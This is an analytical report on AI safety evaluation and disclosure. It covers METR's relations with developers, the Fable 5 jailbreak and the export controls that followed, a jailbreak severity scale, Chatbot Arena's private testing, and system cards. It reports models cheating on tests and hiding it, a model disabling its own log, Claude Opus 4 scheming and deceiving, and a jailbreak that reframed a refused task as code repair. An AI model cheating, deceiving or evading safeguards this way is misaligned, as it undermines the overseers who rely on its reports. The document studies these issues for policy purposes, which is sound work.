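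An evaluator also has to guard the secrets it may not publish. METR limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by a codename. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through part of its system that it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

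### Whether publication costs testers their access

The main objection to this view is that developers, who do not have to invite anyone, will respond to criticism by admitting fewer testers or friendlier ones. The public would then learn less than it does under an approval clause. METR's experience so far suggests otherwise. The table lists four critical reports and the work METR did with the same developer afterwards.

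| METR's criticism | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2025: Anthropic may have been overconfident that it would notice hidden misbehaviour in Opus 4 | Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026: Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 had missed some minor misbehaviour | Later that month, METR published the results of three weeks spent attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring |
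| May 2026: Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research | METR tested Opus 5.5 before release and got employee-like access |
| June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to measure its ability reliably | By October, METR had helped test OpenAI's own monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities |

The May review is the best evidence because it was the harshest. METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It criticised the small staff survey Anthropic had relied on and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic announced that METR staff were working in its offices.

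Four developers also accepted that they could not veto publication of the Frontier Risk Report, and still showed METR more than they had before. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), this deeper access let METR reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

These cases show that developers can tolerate a good deal of public criticism, but not how they would react to a much worse verdict. In all three of its critical reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, but disputed how well Anthropic had supported that conclusion. In March, for example, METR accepted that Opus 4.6 posed very little danger, partly because the public had already used it for weeks without a major incident. No outside evaluator appears to have published a warning, just before a launch, that a leading model was too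 dangerous to release. A company with billions of dollars at stake might react very differently to such a warning.

METR is also an unusual tester, and people would notice if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped inviting it. A small firm that depends on testing contracts could lose its next one without anyone outside knowing.

There is no clear public case of a developer cutting off a partner tester for its criticism. UK AISI lost early access to a Claude model in September 2026, but that was at the American government's request. Short testing periods are common, so they are poor evidence that a developer is punishing a tester. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and give no sign that either had offended Anthropic. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5, so that release offers no example either.

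Any retaliation would be hard to detect. A developer need not explain why it chose a different evaluator, and under the silent exit in METR's pilot, outsiders would not have known that a company had withdrawn. There is better evidence that evaluators who publish hold back to protect their relationships with developers. METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and some decisions during it. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might have dropped weak claims anyway, but the comparisons would have been useful to a customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

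Developers may still turn to friendlier testers as more organisations enter the field. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. A wider choice of evaluators brings in more expertise but also lets developers replace a troublesome one more easily. If every evaluator insisted on the right to publish its conclusions, a developer would gain much less by switching.

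A law could go further by requiring developers to give qualified evaluators access to their models. The EU's Code of Practice already asks for outside tests of most new models, but it does not give the testers the right to publish what they find. If developers had to give evaluators access and let them publish, they could not avoid criticism by inviting nobody. They could still choose the least critical evaluator available, unless a regulator or another independent body made the choice.

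## Evidence on what happens when findings travel beyond the developer

Findings leave a company when evaluators publish them, but they can also get out when business partners talk to officials, members of closed groups leak, or early users rebel against the terms of their access. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when a partner's report of a jailbreak reached the US government. Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide within about a day and a half.

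### How the Fable 5 finding reached the government

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

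Amazon's researchers then tested Fable 5. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, develops competing models and had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. GeekWire reported that Amazon planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026) cited a *Politico* source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Amazon may have run the tests on its own initiative.

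The researchers found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but did some of the same work when they presented it as ordinary repair. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The table combines this account with those of Axios and Anthropic. Times are Eastern.

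| When | Who told whom | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Between 9 and 11 June | Amazon told Anthropic | The jailbreak; the exact date is not public |
| 11 June | Jassy told White House officials, then Bessent | The jailbreak, and a wider worry about the hacking ability of all leading models |
| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials | Amazon's written report; what the others contributed is not public |
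| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government called Anthropic | A 90-minute deadline to take both models down because of a "national security threat" |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic | Export controls on both models, without details of the concern |
| By 13 June | Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert | The full report, for an outside opinion |

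The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night to tell him the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

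Herrera and Nolan's sources describe Jassy's warning as almost accidental, while Axios's sources describe an urgent report to officials. Both may be accurate, because Amazon could have sent the report after the call. Either way, Anthropic was the last to learn how seriously officials took the finding, although it was the only company that could fix the problem.

### Three accounts of its seriousness

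Anthropic maintained from the start that the jailbreak was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the flaws described in that report were few, simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

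On 30 June, Anthropic gave its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, had also produced the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic argued that Amazon's method had only got low-risk requests past its filters, which block such requests as a precaution.

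David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a different account on X on 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the unrestricted hacking skills of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to the company's earlier disputes with the administration. New Kerala (2026) quoted him as writing that neither the partner nor the government shared Anthropic's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious.

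Sacks presented this account as what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The account is therefore at least partly second-hand, and the passages reporters quoted contain no technical evidence.

Moussouris runs a company that helps organisations handle reports of flaws, and she co-wrote the international standards on the subject. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard. The researchers had given the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable repaired the code, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. She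 argued that defenders do this work every day, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at defence.

Moussouris had read Amazon's report, and believed she was the only outside expert who had. But Anthropic had chosen her, which made her less persuasive to officials. One of them described her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals supported her position in an open letter. Moussouris acknowledged that they hadn't seen the report, so their letter is better evidence about how useful such models are to defenders than about what Amazon had found.

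On the seriousness of the jailbreak, Anthropic has the stronger case. It named the models it had compared, including a competitor's and one that anybody can download. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it has not published them. Officials did have a good argument that the comparisons don't resolve, which is that only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so a small gap in them could matter more than a large gap in a weaker model's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, but Amazon's report showed only a small gap in Fable's safeguards.

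Accounts differ on whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was "we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic may well have been willing to discuss a fix but not to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of users over a flaw it considered trivial.

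### Other reasons for the directive

Officials had been worrying about access to Mythos for weeks. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version, and the administration had approved it. The company later added about 50 more. The *Washington Post* reported that one of them was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut the firm off when asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

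A person familiar with the decision also told Albergotti (2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Fortune reported instead that officials suspected the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for either version.

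The finding may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude might settle the matter. That would be a strange remedy for a dangerous technical flaw unless officials were also reacting to a company they distrusted.

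### How the models returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington on the weekend after the shutdown, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. CAISI and the NSA then told the company that its proposed changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

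Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, which partly confirmed Moussouris's warning. The government had forced the model offline over its old safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the government's own researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

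The directive affected many people who had no part in the dispute. Fable's users lost the model for more than two weeks, and the first security teams to regain Mythos 5 did so after about two weeks. The European Union had just been offered access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers behind it for models used over the internet. The government lifted the controls before a court could rule on them.

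### What the case shows about findings made before release

Amazon found the jailbreak after release, so the case is limited as evidence about partner testing. Anyone with a Fable subscription could have found it too, so an NDA on pre-release testers would not have kept the finding secret. The damage was also large because people were already using the model. If Amazon had found the jailbreak in May, the government could have asked Anthropic to delay the launch without taking anything away from customers.

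Testers also found weaknesses in Fable before release, but nothing comparable happened. The US government, UK AISI and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. CNAS, drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports that UK AISI produced a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic evidently did not count this as a universal jailbreak, since it said that no tester had found one. As described, UK AISI's finding sounds at least as serious as Amazon's. But Anthropic heard about it from a tester it was already working with, and the public read about it alongside the company's account of its other safeguards.

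Findings are not necessarily harmless when they travel by an agreed route. American officials had helped to test Fable and already knew it well, yet they reacted to Amazon's report as if it had revealed something new. A pre-release finding could provoke the same reaction if another company's chief executive phoned the Treasury secretary about it.

The case also affected how the next unreleased model was handled. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while the company held daily technical discussions with officials. OpenAI initially limited the model to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. Ten days before the Fable directive, Executive Order 14409 had described such cooperation as voluntary. But companies had since seen what could happen if they disagreed with the government about a finding. One person familiar with the matter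 called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

### The jailbreak severity framework

Anthropic and the government argued about whether Amazon's jailbreak was "serious" without an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version soon after Fable returned.

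The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
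| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | The same technique works on many targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. They can then use their judgement to raise the level, but never to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

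Anthropic illustrates that last rule with Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw of December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero if it let a model find the flaw today, because every security scanner already detects it.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably score zero too. If every other model could produce the same demonstration, Fable gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic may be right about this, but its role in writing a scale that would have supported its own position is awkward. The scores will be more convincing if someone other than the affected developer assigns them, especially for capability gain, which depends on which models are used for comparison.

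The discoverability measure is the most relevant to confidentiality. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, scores zero on this measure, while a public one gets the full score. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity even though the model has not changed. This is a sensible way to describe danger, but it gives a developer a formal reason to tell a finder that publishing would make the problem worse.

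The draft contains no reporting rules. It sets no deadline for telling the government, other developers or the public about a jailbreak at any level. Anthropic made some separate promises on 30 June:

- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the appropriate officials, though it did not define "quickly".
- It will begin deploying preliminary defences immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastating effect on a power grid.
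- A new team will watch the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.
- The government will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.

Only Anthropic made these promises, and they would not have prevented the Fable crisis, because officials heard about the jailbreak from Amazon. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent intake process, in which they would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and decide how to disclose it. Under such a process, Bessent could have passed Jassy's warning to specialists, who could have checked within days whether GPT-5.5 did the same thing.

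On 22 November, nearly five months after publication, Anthropic's page still called the framework an early draft. Nothing public shows that the other companies or the government have adopted it. The framework also covers only hacking, so its scale doesn't apply to a biology jailbreak. Nor does it apply to the earlier example of a model that switches off its log, because nobody had to trick that model into misbehaving.

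### The SharePoint inquiry

Closed information-sharing groups in software security provide better evidence about leaks than AI testing does, because they have existed for longer. Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security firms that sign non-disclosure agreements advance details of flaws, so that they can prepare defences before Microsoft publishes a fix.

In July 2025 attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China.

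The timing suggested a leak. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in Berlin in May and privately reported it to Microsoft. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a security firm in the programme, told Reuters that Microsoft had notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July, a day before it released its first fixes. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the information to build the attack.

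Bloomberg reported on 25 July that Microsoft was investigating this possibility, but the company does not appear to have published a conclusion. The attackers could have found the flaws themselves or learned of them from somebody connected with the contest. At least a dozen Chinese firms belonged to the programme, and the information could also have leaked through reports made under China's 48-hour reporting rule, but the rule's existence does not prove that this happened.

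Without waiting for proof, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. Those members now get a written description at the same time as the public fix, so they have little early warning.

Microsoft had caught a member leaking once before. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website, and it contained material Microsoft had shared with the programme. That May, Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security firm, for breaking its NDA. Investigators could trace the leak because the attackers had copied Microsoft's material. A member who wrote new attack code from the description of a flaw would leave no such evidence.

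### The PHP, Sora and Mythos Preview cases

A leak can do harm even if attackers hardly use it. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and website owners feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before everyone could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily restricted access to their sites.

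By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks. Most of the known harm from the leak therefore came from precautions. These may have been wise, and nobody can say how many attacks they prevented.

The clearest example from partner testing of an AI model involved access to the model rather than a safety finding. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to Sora, its video generator. On 26 November 2024, about 20 of them put a page on the Hugging Face platform that let anyone make videos with Sora. OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists about three hours later. It released Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

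The artists were protesting against their terms. In an open letter they complained that they were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. The controls on publication, which were meant to prevent a breach, had therefore helped to cause this one. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, and that it asked artists only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development. The protesters exposed the product for an afternoon and did not release the model itself, so a rival could have learned how good the videos were but not how to copy them.

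Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview was potentially much more serious. Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders reached the restricted model in April 2026 using information from a data breach. Neither the number of people involved nor any resulting attack appears to be well documented. Unlike a leaked report on a single flaw, access to Mythos lets someone look for new flaws in any software they choose. Even the strictest confidentiality rules for testers would do little to prevent access through a stolen password or an exposed login page.

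### Harm to competitive position

Developers often justify confidentiality by saying that rivals could gain an advantage from the findings. There seems to be no documented case of a rival gaining commercially from a leaked safety finding about an unreleased model, and no developer appears to have publicly accused an outside evaluator of passing one on.

The Fable 5 case comes closest. Anthropic lost its best product for 19 days, shortly after filing to go public, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceX competed for its customers. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. But the government caused that harm, and rivals could benefit without learning anything from Amazon's report. OpenAI soon faced a delay of its own. Amazon had more to lose than most, because it owned a large stake in Anthropic and earned money from selling Claude. There is no good evidence that Jassy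 wanted or expected the model to become unavailable, and he told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too.

The absence of documented cases is only weak evidence that rivals do not benefit. Suppose an engineer at one developer hears that a type of prompt gets past a competitor's filters. She tries it on her own company's model, finds the same weakness and fixes it. To an outsider, this looks like ordinary safety work. Her company may believe it found the problem on its own, especially if she passed on the idea without saying where it came from.

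Release timing is equally hard to interpret, because developers already watch each other closely. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026 that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Nothing suggests that a tester had leaked information, but the timing might have looked much the same if one had. Many findings also become public within days or weeks, when the developer publishes the system card, so a leak would usually give a rival only a short head start.

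Companies that suspect a leak also have reasons to keep quiet. If they made an accusation, customers would infer that there was something to hide, and other testers would see that the company might sue them. Developers do sue when they think the loss is large enough. In 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained xAI's secrets by hiring xAI's staff. That suit concerned employees, who typically know far more about how a company builds its models than a tester with a week of black-box access.

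Some leaks that help rivals would also benefit the public. If a leaked jailbreak helps Google protect Gemini, the public is safer and Anthropic loses very little. The commercial danger comes mainly from leaks of business information that testers pick up while testing. Developers could show how real that danger is by disclosing how often they have found testers breaching NDAs and what kind of information leaked. None of the leading companies appears to have done so.

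## Evidence on whether findings are buried

A leak usually leaves a trace, such as attack code on a website, but a finding that nobody passes on may leave none. People also use the word "burying" for several different failures:

- Nobody records the finding, so there is nothing to disclose.
- The developer's staff record it but keep it from the people who decide on the release.
- The developer publishes the favourable results and leaves out the rest.
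- The developer or tester publishes it too late for anyone to act on it.

### The GPT-4 red-teamer who went to the board

Nathan Labenz made the best-known complaint that a developer kept findings from decision-makers, in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* His company, Waymark, was an early OpenAI customer and got access to GPT-4 in August 2022. He asked to join the safety review and worked on it unpaid for two months, about 80 hours a week.

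Labenz thought the project was poor. He judged half of the roughly 30 red-teamers to be engaged, and OpenAI gave the group little guidance. Many underestimated the model because their prompts stopped it from reasoning step by step. Some of the model's abilities may therefore have gone unrecorded without anyone meaning to hide them.

The early version complied with any request. When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI later supplied a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it still failed to refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

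He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. But he warned that the company did not have the model under control, and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. When he asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for release, the staff would not tell him.

Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested that he talk to OpenAI's board. The member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about a conversation with Labenz, and the company removed Labenz from the project for "talking to people outside of OpenAI". By his account, staff told the board member that he could not be trusted, and she replied that she would pursue the matter internally.

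Labenz's essay gives OpenAI's side only in his retelling. The company had a reasonable complaint, since he had discussed an unreleased model with outsiders. But it removed him as a tester just after he had told a director something she apparently didn't know. OpenAI did not bury his concerns completely, since they did reach her, but it is worrying that they reached her only because he went around the staff running the project.

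The case is also old. OpenAI had a few hundred employees at the time and has since worked with METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. Labenz himself was reassured when OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards.

He kept the story to himself for about a year because he did not want to publicise criminal uses of the model and worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He went public in November 2023, after the board had dismissed Altman. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him, dates his account to 22 November. One of his test prompts made GPT-4 write messages to trick a chosen victim into revealing information. The prompt worked on every version until November 2023, when a new version refused it.

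A company can reduce the risk of such a failure by requiring its staff to pass outside criticism upwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise that executives who decide to release a model will send the board the test report and "any external feedback" before going ahead. The assessment gave Anthropic 77% for its commitments to share test results, but only 50% for outside replication, because nothing in the policy required third parties to repeat the tests. These scores rate Anthropic's promises and don't show whether any director read a tester's report.

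### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence of selective publication concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Users ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, adjusted for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names.

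Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To trace unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025, including models' answers about their own identity. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4, or 43 counting the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories none. A developer could see the scores of all its variants and release the highest-scoring one, while the other scores stayed private.

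Publishing only the best of several results can mislead readers even when every published number is correct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, and its developer runs the same 50-task safety test five times. By chance, the model misbehaves on 4, 7, 3, 6 and 5 tasks, which is 25 out of 250, or 10%. If the developer publishes only the third run, readers see a rate of 6%.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the results vary by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 10 identical entries will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of the typical size of the errors) above the true value, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Singh and colleagues simulated this for Chatbot Arena. In one place they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. Both results cannot be right for the same amount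 of variation, because testing more variants should produce a larger gain. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

The site's operators disputed both the size of the effect and the method. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. The operators' own simulation, based on the site's data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they said the researchers had confused chance errors with real differences between variants. They argued that if one variant really is better, helping its developer find it is part of a benchmark's job.

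Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena pointed out that chance could easily explain the gap, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so even a lucky gain of 11 points might move a model up a place or two. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

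LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the error. Chance alone seems to add much less than 100 points, and new votes gradually correct it. But LMArena's reply does not address the missing scores. LMArena said that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test privately, and that it published scores only for models the public could use. The programmer Simon Willison replied that the unpublished scores would help people understand how well developers were doing at building useful models.

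Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models were on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the large developers to keep submitting their models. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, the site would mark the winning variant's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

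The Chatbot Arena case shows that large developers test many variants and publish few of the results when the rules allow it. It is not evidence that Meta hid a safety problem, because Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. Developers would be at least as tempted to withhold results from a safety test, where a bad score could delay a launch.

### What government testers publish

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, as NIST announced. The news pages of NIST and CAISI's separate reports show at least seven public evaluations, some of them later than May. Six concern Chinese models:

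- several DeepSeek models, in 2025
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in December 2025
- DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026
- Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in July 2026
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also in July and jointly with UK AISI
- Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August 2026.

The seventh is a joint pre-release test with UK AISI, from when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute.

Only four of the seven reports cover tests that CAISI had finished by its May announcement, which is about a tenth of the 40. This figure is rough because one report may cover several evaluations and the list of public reports may be incomplete. Developers made some other findings public, such as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

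CAISI's remit covers both American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it has practical reasons to publish more about Chinese models. Anyone can download most of them, so CAISI needs no agreement with the developer and learns few of its secrets. Politics may also play a part, because a government that wants to promote American AI has an obvious reason to publicise its rivals' weaknesses first. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST.

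American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 alongside Kimi K2 Thinking's. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5. The report does not name those models, so customers can't tell from the report which American products are so much better at hacking.

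The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent the administration a letter asking it to let CAISI publish where possible (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, so either the pause was short or officials never applied it to Chinese models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that results under the White House framework were still secret, so the public could not tell whether the models had serious problems.

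When a report is published also matters. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out 31 and 36 days after the models did. A late report can still help a company decide whether to use a model, but it cannot prevent misuse by criminals who have already downloaded the model.

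UK AISI's record is harder to reduce to a ratio because it publishes some results in reports that cover many models and some jointly with CAISI, while others appear only in developers' system cards. It has published unwelcome results about leading models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes how UK AISI reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and that most did not admit it when asked. The developer does not always decide whether a result is withheld, since OpenAI has said that government testers sometimes want their results kept private.

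### How much system cards reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outside organisations did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them.

A system card may also name a tester without giving the tester's full results. OpenAI, for example, sometimes publishes only its own summary of them. Anthropic at least disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had reached no conclusion.

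AI companies seem to be disclosing less about their models in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers scored companies out of 100 on how much they revealed about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* says the researchers changed the criteria, which may explain part of the fall. But cooperation also weakened, since all nine companies scored in both years prepared their own reports in 2024, while in 2025 the researchers had to prepare those for Anthropic and Mistral.

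The index covers much more than safety testing, so a low score doesn't show that a company hid a dangerous result, and the company may never have run the test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 outside sources and found that developers reported little on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. If a system card doesn't mention bias, a reader cannot tell whether the developer found a problem, found none or didn't look.

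### Unwelcome findings that did come out

The clearest evidence that developers don't always bury findings comes from Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it launched the finished model. It could have described only the later version, and few outsiders would have known that anything was missing.

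The case shows that a developer will sometimes publish a very damaging judgement about its own work. But Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem by then, so publishing the warning did the company less harm. Readers also learned of the warning on launch day, too late to influence the decision to release. It is harder to know what Anthropic would have done if Apollo had given the same advice about the final version.

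METR's record supports the same conclusion. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists evaluations it carried out in partnership with developers, including the June 2026 test that exposed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and a September test of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, but readers learned that it was missing.

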